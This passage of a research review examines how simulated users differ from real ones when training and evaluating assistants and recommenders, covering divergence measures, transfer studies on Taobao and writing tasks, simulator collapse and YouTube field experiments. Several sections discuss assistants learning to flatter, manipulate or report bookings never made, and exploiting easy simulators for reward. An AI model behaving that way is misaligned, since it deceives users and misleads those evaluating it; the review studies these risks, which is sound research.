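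This has two possible explanations. The check accepts only one final state of the database, so it can reject a solution that would have satisfied a real customer, and later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and rewards. But some participants may have believed an agent that had not done what they asked, like the simulated traveler who gives a thumbs-up for a flight that nobody booked. The published figures don't separate the two explanations, but checking each failed conversation by hand could.

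### Behaviors that simulators miss or invent

Averages can hide a lack of variety. If half of all users write three words and half write sixty, a simulator that always writes about thirty matches the average but not any actual user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole populations of real and simulated users, for 24 simulators.

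They started from samples of 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and about writing, and gave each simulator the goals that the real users had pursued. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, covering requests, reactions, background information, style and the function of each message. Another model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into 500 groups of similar behavior. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in group c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

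JS = ½ Σ P(c) log[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log[Q(c)/M(c)]

which is zero if both populations are spread over the groups in the same way, and grows as they separate.

As a baseline, the team compared the real conversations with other real ones that had similar goals, which scored 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. UserLM-8b had the lowest score for writing, 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next best at 0.466.

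In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the groups of users who reject a solution, ask for an alternative or point out an error. It did not reproduce the terse, businesslike and commanding users, and it added users full of thanks, greetings and farewells who were not found among the real ones.

The groups seem to be meaningful. When 15 people saw three descriptions, two of them from the same group, they picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A bigger problem is that the real users talked to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model. Real users might write differently to a newer assistant, so some of the gap may come from the change of assistant. The baseline doesn't correct for this, because both of its halves come from WildChat.

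Mehri and colleagues also compared the simulators with each other and found a divergence below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons, much less than between any simulator and real users. So a second simulator is often a weak check on the first. Mixing simulators helped only a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226.

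### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

Naous and colleagues trace these errors to how developers train assistants. They built UserLM-8b from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to be helpful. Starting from a version already trained as an assistant gave worse predictions of what users wrote. On PRISM, a collection of conversations outside UserLM's training data, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step. UserLM-8b scored 7.4, while a prompted Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters scored 20.8 and one with 8 billion scored 36.3, so the larger assistant predicted users less well than the smaller one.

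Another test measured how often a simulator stays in its role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the role of a user who wants the answer in only 39% of cases, and otherwise began to answer the question itself. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role in 80% of cases, and UserLM-8b in 94%.

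A model's quality as an assistant seems to be a poor predictor of how well it simulates users. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but in their six tests, GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini on three and loses on three. In later comparisons, Mehri and colleagues found that larger models imitated users better in the Gemma and gpt-oss families, while the smaller model did better in the Llama family. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were more realistic users among OpenAI's GPT models, but not reliably among others.

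In the best-known result from the UserLM work, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% on 65 programming and arithmetic tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Although GPT-4o is long out of date, the reasoning about its scores still matters. Naous and colleagues considered the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b also added demands in 44% of cases, such as not using certain built-in functions. Real users add demands too, but nobody measured whether they do so as often on these tasks.

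### What profiles and adversarial training achieved

A simulator can differ from people in many ways and still be accurate for a narrower purpose, such as identifying the best of several assistants. The strongest evidence for this comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues' *SimulatorArena* (2025). They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on writing a document, then rated the assistant. They then had GPT-4o play the users in new conversations with the same assistants and rate the results.

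With a plain prompt, the simulated student wrote about 90 words per message, while real students wrote 16. The team then gave the simulator a profile of each user, which GPT-4o wrote from that user's real conversation. The profile could include what the user knew, what kind of document they wanted, and more than 25 habits, such as asking for clarification or making grammar mistakes. With these profiles, the simulated student's messages shrank to about 24 words.

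Dou and colleagues compared the ratings by averaging them within 27 groups, one for each pairing of an assistant with a difficulty level or document type. The rank correlation between the simulated and human averages, which would be 1 if both put the groups in the same order, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

This validates the simulator as a way of ranking assistants, at less than 3% of the cost of human testing. It doesn't validate individual conversations, because averaging hides how they differ from real ones. People also disagreed a lot with each other. Among pairs who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 42% gave ratings more than a point apart on a ten-point scale. The ranking was also fairly easy in the writing task, because people rated all the assistants about equally except two weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. During training,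 developers must distinguish assistants of similar quality, which is harder.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, tested a simulator against a deployed product, the mental-health chatbot Ash from Slingshot AI. They fine-tuned a Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions, then improved it in rounds. In each round a discriminator learned to tell simulated sessions from real ones and estimated after every message the probability pₜ that the session was real. The reward for a simulated message was the change it caused in the log-odds:

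rₜ = log[pₜ/(1 − pₜ)] − log[pₜ₋₁/(1 − pₜ₋₁)]

Where this reward was especially high or low, the simulator wrote eight alternatives and was trained to prefer the most convincing one over the least convincing.

The team judged the result by how often GPT-5 found a problem in a chatbot's messages, such as a dismissive or confusing reply. The rate was 3.02% in real sessions, 3.07% to 3.31% with fine-tuned simulators, and 0.98% to 2.54% with prompted ones. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between simulated and real rates rose from 0.528 before the adversarial rounds to 0.818 after the second. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 14 chatbots, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.94 for the higher one. That value also came from the best of several simulator versions that the team tried on the same chatbots.

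Zhu and colleagues also report that simulation reproduced an A/B test in which some real users got the existing chatbot and others got a modified one. The modified chatbot had been trained on simulator-generated examples of problems, which should have made problems rarer.

| Chatbot | Simulated, before → after | Real, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| A (Qwen) | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B (Llama) | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
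| C (GPT) | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The simulation correctly showed that the modification didn't help. But the description of all three trends as consistent is wrong for chatbot C, whose real rate fell slightly. Only chatbot A's real change was statistically significant. The simulator in this comparison appears to be the version from before adversarial training, so the A/B test supports fine-tuning on real sessions but provides little evidence about what adversarial training adds.

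### When the assistant changes

All these tests check a simulator against conversations with particular assistants, but training changes how the assistant behaves. Profiles and summaries can then cause errors in addition to the coverage problem described earlier.

User profiles written from an old assistant's transcripts can describe a reaction to that assistant as a trait of the user. Suppose all users are alike and lose patience whenever an assistant forgets a request, which the old assistant did in 30% of conversations. The profiles will describe 30% of the users as impatient. If a new assistant never forgets, every real user will stay calm, but 30% of the simulated ones will still have instructions to be impatient. If it always forgets, every real user will lose patience, but 70% of the simulated ones will have instructions to be patient. The simulator matches the old assistant's record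 perfectly but understates both the improvement and the deterioration.

The user profiles that Dou and colleagues use carry this risk because they come from the same conversations that the simulator replays. The context that Zhu and colleagues supply also carries it, because it includes a summary of the session to be simulated. A profile based on what the user did before the conversation would avoid the problem but would hold less information.

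*ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) directly tests how simulators handle an unfamiliar assistant. Google researchers collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Some shoppers got a helpful assistant and others got one designed to misread their requests and search badly, but they didn't know which they had. The team built simulators using only the conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the bad one.

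A simulator that relied on a prompt alone stayed polite and patient. Another was fine-tuned on the human conversations, and a third looked up similar human examples before each message. Both of these expressed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as real shoppers had, which shows that a simulator fitted to one assistant can react sensibly to another. But a discriminator identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial.

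Shoppers could see what the bad assistant was doing wrong. If an assistant has learned to flatter users, or to report bookings it never made, they may not notice the change from the old one. Even if a simulator produces annoyed replies when it asks for a red dress and is shown blue shoes, it might not doubt a false confirmation, and it might not believe one as often as people do.

### Persuasion, flattery and deception

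How easily an assistant can influence a simulated user is the user's most important property for studying manipulation. The comparisons above mostly measure other things, such as message length, politeness, task success and average ratings, but a few of their results are relevant to influence.

Simulated users differ greatly from real ones in mental-health support. Zhu and colleagues counted "change talk", in which a user sets a goal or commits to a healthy action. It appeared in about 15% of messages from real users and about 40% of those from prompted simulators. The prompted simulators also agreed with the chatbot too often. Open aggression toward the chatbot occurred at a rate of about 0.5% among real users and was almost absent when GPT-4o played the user. If an assistant were rewarded for getting clients to commit to a plan, such simulated clients would make nearly any approach look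 effective. The fine-tuned simulators came much closer to the real rates.

Users who rarely object also hide an assistant's faults. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, an invented fact about the user counts as a problem only if the user corrects it. Even the simulator from the third adversarial round produced too few of these cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such cases depend on particular conversation histories, which may be rarer in simulation. Another possibility is that simulated users leave more inventions uncorrected.

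In a test closer to persuasion, Naous and colleagues had a simulated user ask a factual question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and proposed a different topic. Playing the user, GPT-4o kept to its question in 71% of cases, a small Llama model in 55% and UserLM-8b in 95%. Naous and colleagues treat a higher rate as better, since users should be stubborn about what they came for, but they had no human rate for comparison. A person with an idle question about an old song might follow the new topic, so a simulator that almost never does could be as unrealistic as one that does too often.

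El and Zou's sales experiment gave people and simulated personas the same kind of choice, and the trained model's pitches won about equally often with each group. These win rates are averages, so different pitches could have persuaded each group. The experiment also did not test whether people would believe a false claim as readily as the personas did.

To compare simulators with people directly, researchers would give both the same messages, some honest and some flattering or false, and measure beliefs or choices before and after. Both groups would also need a control condition without the message, since people and models can change their answers simply from being asked twice. Comparing the average change would not be enough. If 2% of people are very easy to manipulate and the rest are not, a simulator in which every user is swayed slightly could produce the same average, yet an assistant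 trained on it could learn something quite different.

It would matter if simulated users objected to manipulation either less or more than real people do. Suppose that with real people a failed manipulation loses as much reward as a successful one gains. By the earlier formula, manipulation then raises expected reward only with users who are more likely gameable than not. If simulated users object so mildly that a failure loses only half as much, the threshold falls from one half to one third, and the policy learns to manipulate some people who will probably resent it. If simulated users object too strongly, the threshold rises, and an assistant trained on them could look safe while real users still reward manipulation.

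## Policies trained in simulation and then tested on real people

The most direct way to find out how well a policy trained in simulation will work with people is to train one and let people use it. Comparisons between simulated and real users don't show this.

### A live test on Taobao

In 2018, Shi and colleagues trained policies in a simulator called Virtual Taobao and then tested them on real people. To collect data for the simulator, they ran a search engine with random ranking settings on part of Taobao's real traffic, which produced about 400 million records. Random settings are useful because they show how shoppers respond to rankings that an ordinary engine would seldom produce.

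The team then trained ranking policies in the simulator. Because a powerful algorithm, such as the TRPO (trust region policy optimization) they used, easily overfits to the virtual shop and then does poorly in the real one, they lowered the reward for unusually large actions:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) / (1 + ρ · max{‖a‖ − μ, 0})

Here a is the list of numbers that sets the ranking formula, ‖a‖ is its length as a vector, and r is the ordinary reward, which is 1 for a purchase. The penalty applies when ‖a‖ exceeds μ, and ρ sets its strength. Shi and colleagues used μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, so a purchase after an action of length 0.06 earns a reward of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Leaving aside effects on later pages, that action is worthwhile only if it makes a purchase over 5% more likely than an unpenalized action would. An action of length 0.51 would have to make a purchase over 50% more likely.

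This penalty is a simple form of the pessimism recommended in theoretical work. Ideally, it would depend on how far a new policy departs from the old one, but Shi and colleagues note that the old policy is unavailable in practice. Most recorded actions were short, so they penalized longer actions instead. This fails to catch short actions that are unlike anything in the records. Even so, on the real site the penalized policy sold more than the unpenalized one, in both number of items and total value.

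The main live test compared the penalized policy, which was trained in simulation, with two policies that the team had trained directly on the records. The first imitated the settings that had preceded purchases. The second also learned to avoid settings that had not led to a purchase, and to keep its actions small. Shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages from the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% for the first policy and 9.8% for the second. In relative terms, its purchase rate was about 5% higher than the first policy's and 3% higher than the second's.

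The result is valuable because it is based on real purchases, but Shi and colleagues give the rates without error margins, and they could test only two policies at a time. The comparison shows that training in the simulator made better use of the records than imitation did, but not how much of the policy's simulated gain carried over to the real site.

The team also tested how quickly such a policy goes out of date. They trained one in a simulator built from a single day's data and tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. They repeated the process with simulators built by behavior cloning, a simpler method that learns to copy the recorded response in each situation. The policy trained in the cloned simulator lost its advantage over random settings faster, and after a month it did worse than random.

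Shi and colleagues argue that behavior cloning assumes a fixed search engine, so its simulated customers may respond wrongly when training changes the engine. Their method learns how both the customers and the engine behave, which should help the simulated customers respond sensibly to a different engine. But the month-later test used later simulators instead of later shoppers, so its measure of aging is only as accurate as those simulators.

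### Changing only the simulator

Virtual Taobao's live test did not include a policy trained in a worse simulator, so it can't show how much the simulator's quality matters. To measure this, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same algorithm, scoring rules and judges, and varied only the simulated user.

All the simulated users came from one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The team created the role-playing version by telling the model to act as a human user with a given goal and to avoid being too detailed. They created the fine-tuned version by training the model on the human turns in WildChat, following Naous and colleagues' approach for UserLM.

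They then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic from a list and saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side. For at least five turns, participants picked the better reply and briefly explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
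| Trained on role-playing user, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned user, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned user, against trained on role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on the role-playing user produced no improvement that people could detect, although the assistant's reward in simulation had risen considerably. The interval includes win rates up to about 55%, so a small benefit is possible. Training on the fine-tuned user produced a moderate but clear improvement.

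Participants often described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, though some found its writing too long or too literary. They liked the thorough, polished drafts from the assistant trained on the role-playing user but often called them stiff and full of bullet points. The original assistant was concise, which suited short pieces, but it sometimes lost track of earlier details.

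The choice of writing tasks probably favored the fine-tuned simulator. In a separate benchmark, its advantage over the role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on problems with a correct answer depends more on the assistant's ability than on how it handles the user.

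The side-by-side design may instead have hidden some differences between the assistants. Because the conversation continued from the chosen reply, each assistant often had to build on text the other had written. That would make it harder to notice faults that accumulate over several of an assistant's own replies.

### Too easy or exploitable?

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant on simulated users that it had not met in training. These included a second fine-tuned simulator, based on WildChat conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The two training judges scored the conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

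| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained on role-playing user | Trained on fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained on the role-playing user scored 88.5 with its own simulator and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Part of this drop occurred because the fine-tuned user is harder to serve, as the original assistant also scored 7.6 points lower with it. Improvement over the original assistant is therefore a fairer measure. The assistant trained on the role-playing user improved by 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with the fine-tuned one, so it kept 60% of its gain. The assistant trained on the fine-tuned user improved by about 20 and 22 points with the same two simulators.

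Suh and colleagues conclude that assistants trained on role-playing users had adapted to a narrow range of behavior specific to their simulators. The assistants may have learned to exploit those simulators, but that should have given them an advantage when tested on the same ones. One assistant scored 88.5 with its own simulator, while another that had not been trained with that simulator scored 88.7.

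The scores fit better with a simulated user that was too easy. The role-playing user wrote clear, cooperative messages, so the assistant never had to learn to handle vague requests or missing information. The assistant may still have exploited the simulated user to some extent, because a small advantage might not show in scores this close to the top of the scale. The difference matters because a penalty on unusual replies may discourage exploitation, but it can't teach an assistant to handle difficult users it never meets in training.

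When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned user, the gap between the assistant trained on that user and one trained on a role-playing user grew with each turn. The gap stayed about the same when they tested with a role-playing user.

The second fine-tuned simulator was also a product of behavior cloning, since it was trained to predict recorded messages. In Virtual Taobao, the policy trained with behavior-cloned customers performed worse than random after a month, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored as well with simulated users from another period as with its own. One likely reason is that the simulator began as a language model with broad knowledge of how people write, whereas Shi and colleagues built their cloned customers from a single day's records. Suh and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Carroll, Shah and others with *Overcooked*,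 a cooperative cooking game, in which a policy trained with a cloned human partner coordinated successfully with real players.

Testing on another simulator ranked the assistants much as people did, but overrated the one trained on the role-playing user. With both fine-tuned simulators, that assistant scored about 12 points above the original, an improvement that participants did not notice. The judges may explain part of this, because they had also supplied the reward in training. An assistant that had learned what they score highly could do well whatever the simulated user did.

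### Real openings, personas and size

The human study included only the simplest role-playing user. To test more elaborate ones, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 recorded conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply. Three language models that had not been judges during training checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the original assistant |
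|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing from the first message | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with a persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Starting from a real person's message clearly helped. In the persona version, each simulated user had a randomly chosen description, such as an impatient person who expects fast answers. The assistant trained this way beat the one trained with real opening messages in only 51.0% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Fine-tuning helped more than either change, and the resulting assistant beat the persona version's in 58.5% of comparisons.

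Suh and colleagues also report that a larger model makes a better simulated user when it is fine-tuned, but not when it role-plays. They suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like real users, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates them more accurately. The figures support this difference only weakly. For fine-tuned users, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters produced an assistant that won 56.8% of comparisons with its predecessor. The same step among Qwen3 role-playing models gave 53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. This improvement is smaller but probably not zero, and the two figures' margins of error overlap.

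*UserRL* (2025), a study of training with simulated users, found that using a stronger model such as GPT-4o to play the user did help training, although the open model Qwen3-32B was a cost-effective substitute. Both studies could be right if a simulator must be capable enough to follow its instructions but ability beyond that adds little.

The WildBench results may also overstate the value of fine-tuning, because the benchmark's conversations come from WildChat, the source of the fine-tuned simulator's training data. The human study doesn't have this problem, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original in 58.1% of comparisons there, compared with 68.4% on WildBench. The tasks also differed, so the size of any bias is unknown. The finding about personas has some further support. When tested with the second fine-tuned simulated user, the assistant trained with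 the persona version scored 76.8, compared with 73.0 for the one trained with the simplest role-playing version and 82.8 for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. But Suh and colleagues did not test the effects of personas or size on people, and both effects could be different there.

### Why CollabLLM got a different result

In 2025, Wu, Galley and colleagues reported in *CollabLLM* that an assistant trained with a simulated user performed better with real people. According to the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, they wanted to correct language models' habit of answering unclear requests immediately, which the models acquire from training on human feedback. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used forward sampling, in which a simulated user continues the conversation after a reply so that training can account for the reply's later effects.

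Neither the type of simulator nor the human test is likely to explain the different results. Suh and colleagues place CollabLLM's simulator among the simplest role-playing kind, and they modeled their own human study on CollabLLM's. But CollabLLM used a larger assistant, and its reward was designed to judge each reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. Suh and colleagues gave one score to a whole conversation, which makes it harder to identify the reply that helped during training.

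The size of the fault training has to correct may also matter. An assistant can learn to ask what the user wants even from an unrealistic simulated user, as long as that user doesn't state its goal at once. Learning which questions people will tolerate, or how they react to a disappointing draft, requires a more realistic simulated user. This explanation is incomplete, because the assistant Suh and colleagues started with probably also answered too quickly.

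The evidence doesn't favor any one of these explanations. Training CollabLLM's assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user, and training Suh and colleagues' assistant with CollabLLM's reward, would help to distinguish between them.

In El and Zou's sales experiment, training on role-playing users also transferred to people. Their simulated customers only chose between finished pitches, so the model never had to respond to anything they wrote. Short interactions leave less room for unrealistic behavior to affect training. But length can't explain the whole difference, because the assistant that Suh and colleagues trained on a role-playing user stayed close to a 50% win rate from the first turn.

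### Simulator collapse and varied users

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, blame poor transfer on a lack of variety in simulated users. Language models often show mode collapse, giving their most typical response far too often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this to the people who rate replies for training. They tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences pushes a model toward typical answers.

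When such a model simulates the user, the policy can specialize in whatever works on the typical response. Yu and colleagues call this simulator collapse and find that the resulting policies transfer poorly to other simulators and to people.

Suppose that 60% of a travel site's customers accept the first suitable flight and 40% want to discuss alternatives. An assistant that always pushes the first flight succeeds with 60% of customers, while one that asks about preferences first succeeds with 80%, losing a few impatient customers from both groups. But if the simulated customer accepts the first flight 95% of the time, pushing appears to succeed in 95% of cases, and training selects it. Reading the simulated conversations one at a time would not reveal the error, because each could have happened with a real customer and only the proportions are wrong.

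One remedy is verbalized sampling, in which the program prompts the model for several possible next messages from the user, with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. This requires no extra training. In the travel example, training would select the right strategy once fewer than 80% of simulated customers accepted the first flight, so the model's probabilities could be quite inaccurate and still help. But a simulator can also produce too much variety. If 90% of real customers accepted the first flight, training against a simulator in which only 60% did would teach the assistant to ask too many questions.

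The other remedy, co-training, replaces the single fixed simulator with a population of simulators that train alongside the policy. The policy then can't rely on how any one of them behaves. But Suh and colleagues note that agents trained together can develop private conventions that fail when a human joins in, so co-trained simulators still need something to keep them close to human behavior.

Yu and colleagues tested both remedies on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark; CooperBench, which tests cooperation; and Persuasion for Good, in which the policy tries to persuade someone to donate to charity. In the best cases, verbalized sampling raised success with unfamiliar simulators by 9% and co-training raised it by 14%, compared with training on a single simulator. They report a similar gain in a study with real users. This result supports their explanation, because the remedies change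 how varied the simulated users are without adding records of human behavior.

The experiment by Zeng and colleagues with a predictable and a more varied simulated customer supports the same conclusion. Raising the temperature mostly changes how a customer phrases things, not what kind of customer it is, but it still prevented the late collapse in the agent's score with an unfamiliar customer. Suh and colleagues' personas, which were also meant to add variety, had a much less certain effect. A model told to be impatient may still show impatience in one typical way, so a list of personas can leave much of the mode collapse in place.

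Variety at the start of training may also not be enough later, because the assistant keeps changing. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator during the assistant's training, or starting short simulated exchanges partway through real conversations so that the simulator has less time to drift from human behavior.

### Nine unfamiliar simulators

Since human tests are expensive, many researchers test their assistants on simulated users that were not part of training. In October 2026, for example, Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS-9B, their own fine-tuned simulator. They then tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine other simulators playing the user.

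With all nine, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and its average was 29.54 compared with 26.10. GPT-5.5 is the far more capable model, so this supports the view that general ability doesn't make a model a good simulated user for training. Even with GPT-5.6, the successor to GPT-5.5, the MIMESIS agent scored 31.10 and the GPT-5.5 agent 26.85.

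Another method raised the average to 31.09 and again improved the score with every simulator. It uses the private thoughts that MIMESIS writes before each message. After a conversation, a coaching model reads these thoughts and the user's next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent is given the note and scores the original reply, and training gives more weight to the words that the note makes more likely. The agent doesn't receive the thoughts or the notes when it is in use.

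The method makes training depend more on the simulator, because errors in the invented thoughts now affect the agent word by word. The agent also improved with other simulators, which suggests that it did not simply learn MIMESIS's quirks. This doesn't rule out errors that all the simulators share.

There is a serious possibility that the simulators share errors. Mehri and colleagues found that some simulators resemble each other much more than any of them resembles real users. Five of the nine test simulators were general-purpose assistants playing a role, and the other four were models trained to simulate people. MIMESIS was trained in a set of environments also used to train one of those four, Osim-8B.

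The number of simulators also makes the result look more certain than it is. All nine comparisons use the same trained agents, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the team repeated the training. A bad result on an unfamiliar simulator is more informative than a good one. Zeng and colleagues' agent lost much of its score with a new simulated customer, which was good evidence that it had become too specialized. Good scores with new simulators show only that the agent doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants saw no benefit from an assistant that had improved by 12 points in such a test.

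Old human data can't fully replace a new test with people. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real customers, and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer. But Zhou and colleagues had already measured the same 63.6% with real customers and an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better agent, and the simulated customers are more realistic than the gap suggests.

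### What the human tests could detect

These human tests mostly measured whether a policy was useful or successful and were not designed to detect manipulation. The Taobao test counted purchases, so a search engine that led shoppers to buy things they later regretted would have scored just as well as one that found what they needed. In Suh and colleagues' study, participants could read the whole blog post and judge it for themselves, so the assistant could hide little from them. A test for false booking confirmations would need to use a task in which users can't see what the assistant has done, and have them rate the assistant again after they find out.

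Persuasion for Good comes closer, because success there means changing what someone does. But a donation can follow from an honest argument or from pressure and false claims, so the success rate alone can't show which a policy has learned to use.

Manipulative behavior may transfer to real people even when helpful behavior transfers poorly. An assistant that has learned to push agreeable simulated users may well fail when real people object. But a false confirmation succeeds if the user trusts it and gives a thumbs-up, and a simulator can get that one reaction right while being wrong about most of a conversation. Helping someone write a personal statement over five turns depends on many more details of how that person responds.

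## Field evidence on how far recommenders change real users

The designers of a simulation decide how easily a recommender can change the simulated users. Field studies can test those decisions by measuring what a recommender leads real people to watch or read, and whether this changes them. Most of the evidence in this section concerns politics on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter).

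### Bots that follow every recommendation

To audit a recommender, researchers often run automated accounts that watch a few videos on a topic and then click on whatever the site recommends. Several audits of YouTube found that the recommendations became increasingly partisan or conspiratorial. But records of real users suggest that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses a simulation to explain how both findings can be true.

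The simulation has 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. Items at the extremes are valuable to a few users and nearly worthless to the rest. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories most resemble a given user's and uses their choices to pick 20 items to offer.

When simulated users chose at random from these lists, they received more and more extreme items wherever they started. For users who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users instead favored items valuable to them, they chose extreme items less often, on average, than they would have from the whole catalog without a recommender.

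A bot that accepts any recommendation overstates how much extreme content people would watch. Suppose that three of 20 recommended videos are extreme, and that a centrist viewer is a tenth as likely to pick any one of these as any one ordinary video. A bot that clicks at random picks an extreme video 15% of the time, whereas the centrist does so about 1.7% of the time (0.3/17.3). After picking one video from each of 60 such lists, the bot has watched about nine extreme videos and the centrist about one. On a real site the gap could grow further, because the recommender bases each new list on what the account has already watched.

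Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present their model as a possible explanation, not a realistic copy of YouTube, and tested only one set of parameters. The model can explain why bots and people end up watching different things, but it can't show whether recommendations change people's preferences, because its simulated users have fixed preferences.

### Copies of real viewers on YouTube

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared bots with real viewing histories on YouTube itself. They selected 125 histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Thirty-two histories came from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right news.

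For each person's viewing history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations, one taking the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Thirty more such videos would widen it by roughly one standard deviation.

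In another experiment, bots copied far-right viewers and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A longer far-right history slowed it further.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that popular accounts of YouTube's manipulative power are overstated. Their results show that in early 2023 the site was not pushing these viewers toward more extreme videos than they chose for themselves. But YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, so the results don't apply to earlier years. The team also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

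The design is weaker as a test of preference change, because a bot has no preferences to change. The team defines a viewer's preference as the difference between what the person watched and what the recommendations alone would have supplied. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, this method would count that taste as the person's own.

Records of real clicks can mislead too. By simple counts, recommenders account for roughly 10% to 30% of a site's activity and revenue, according to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). But someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway. To find out what recommendations cause, researchers need to give similar people different recommendations at random.

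### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), using a video site they built to resemble YouTube. Their four experiments included 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube.

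Some participants received balanced lists, with two videos from each side of the issue. Others received slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the previous video and one on the opposing side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it. The team combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

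The slanted lists changed what people watched, raising the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowering that share among conservatives by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed, although the experiments could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, in which slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

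In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos. Liu and colleagues assigned them sequences that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and again found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

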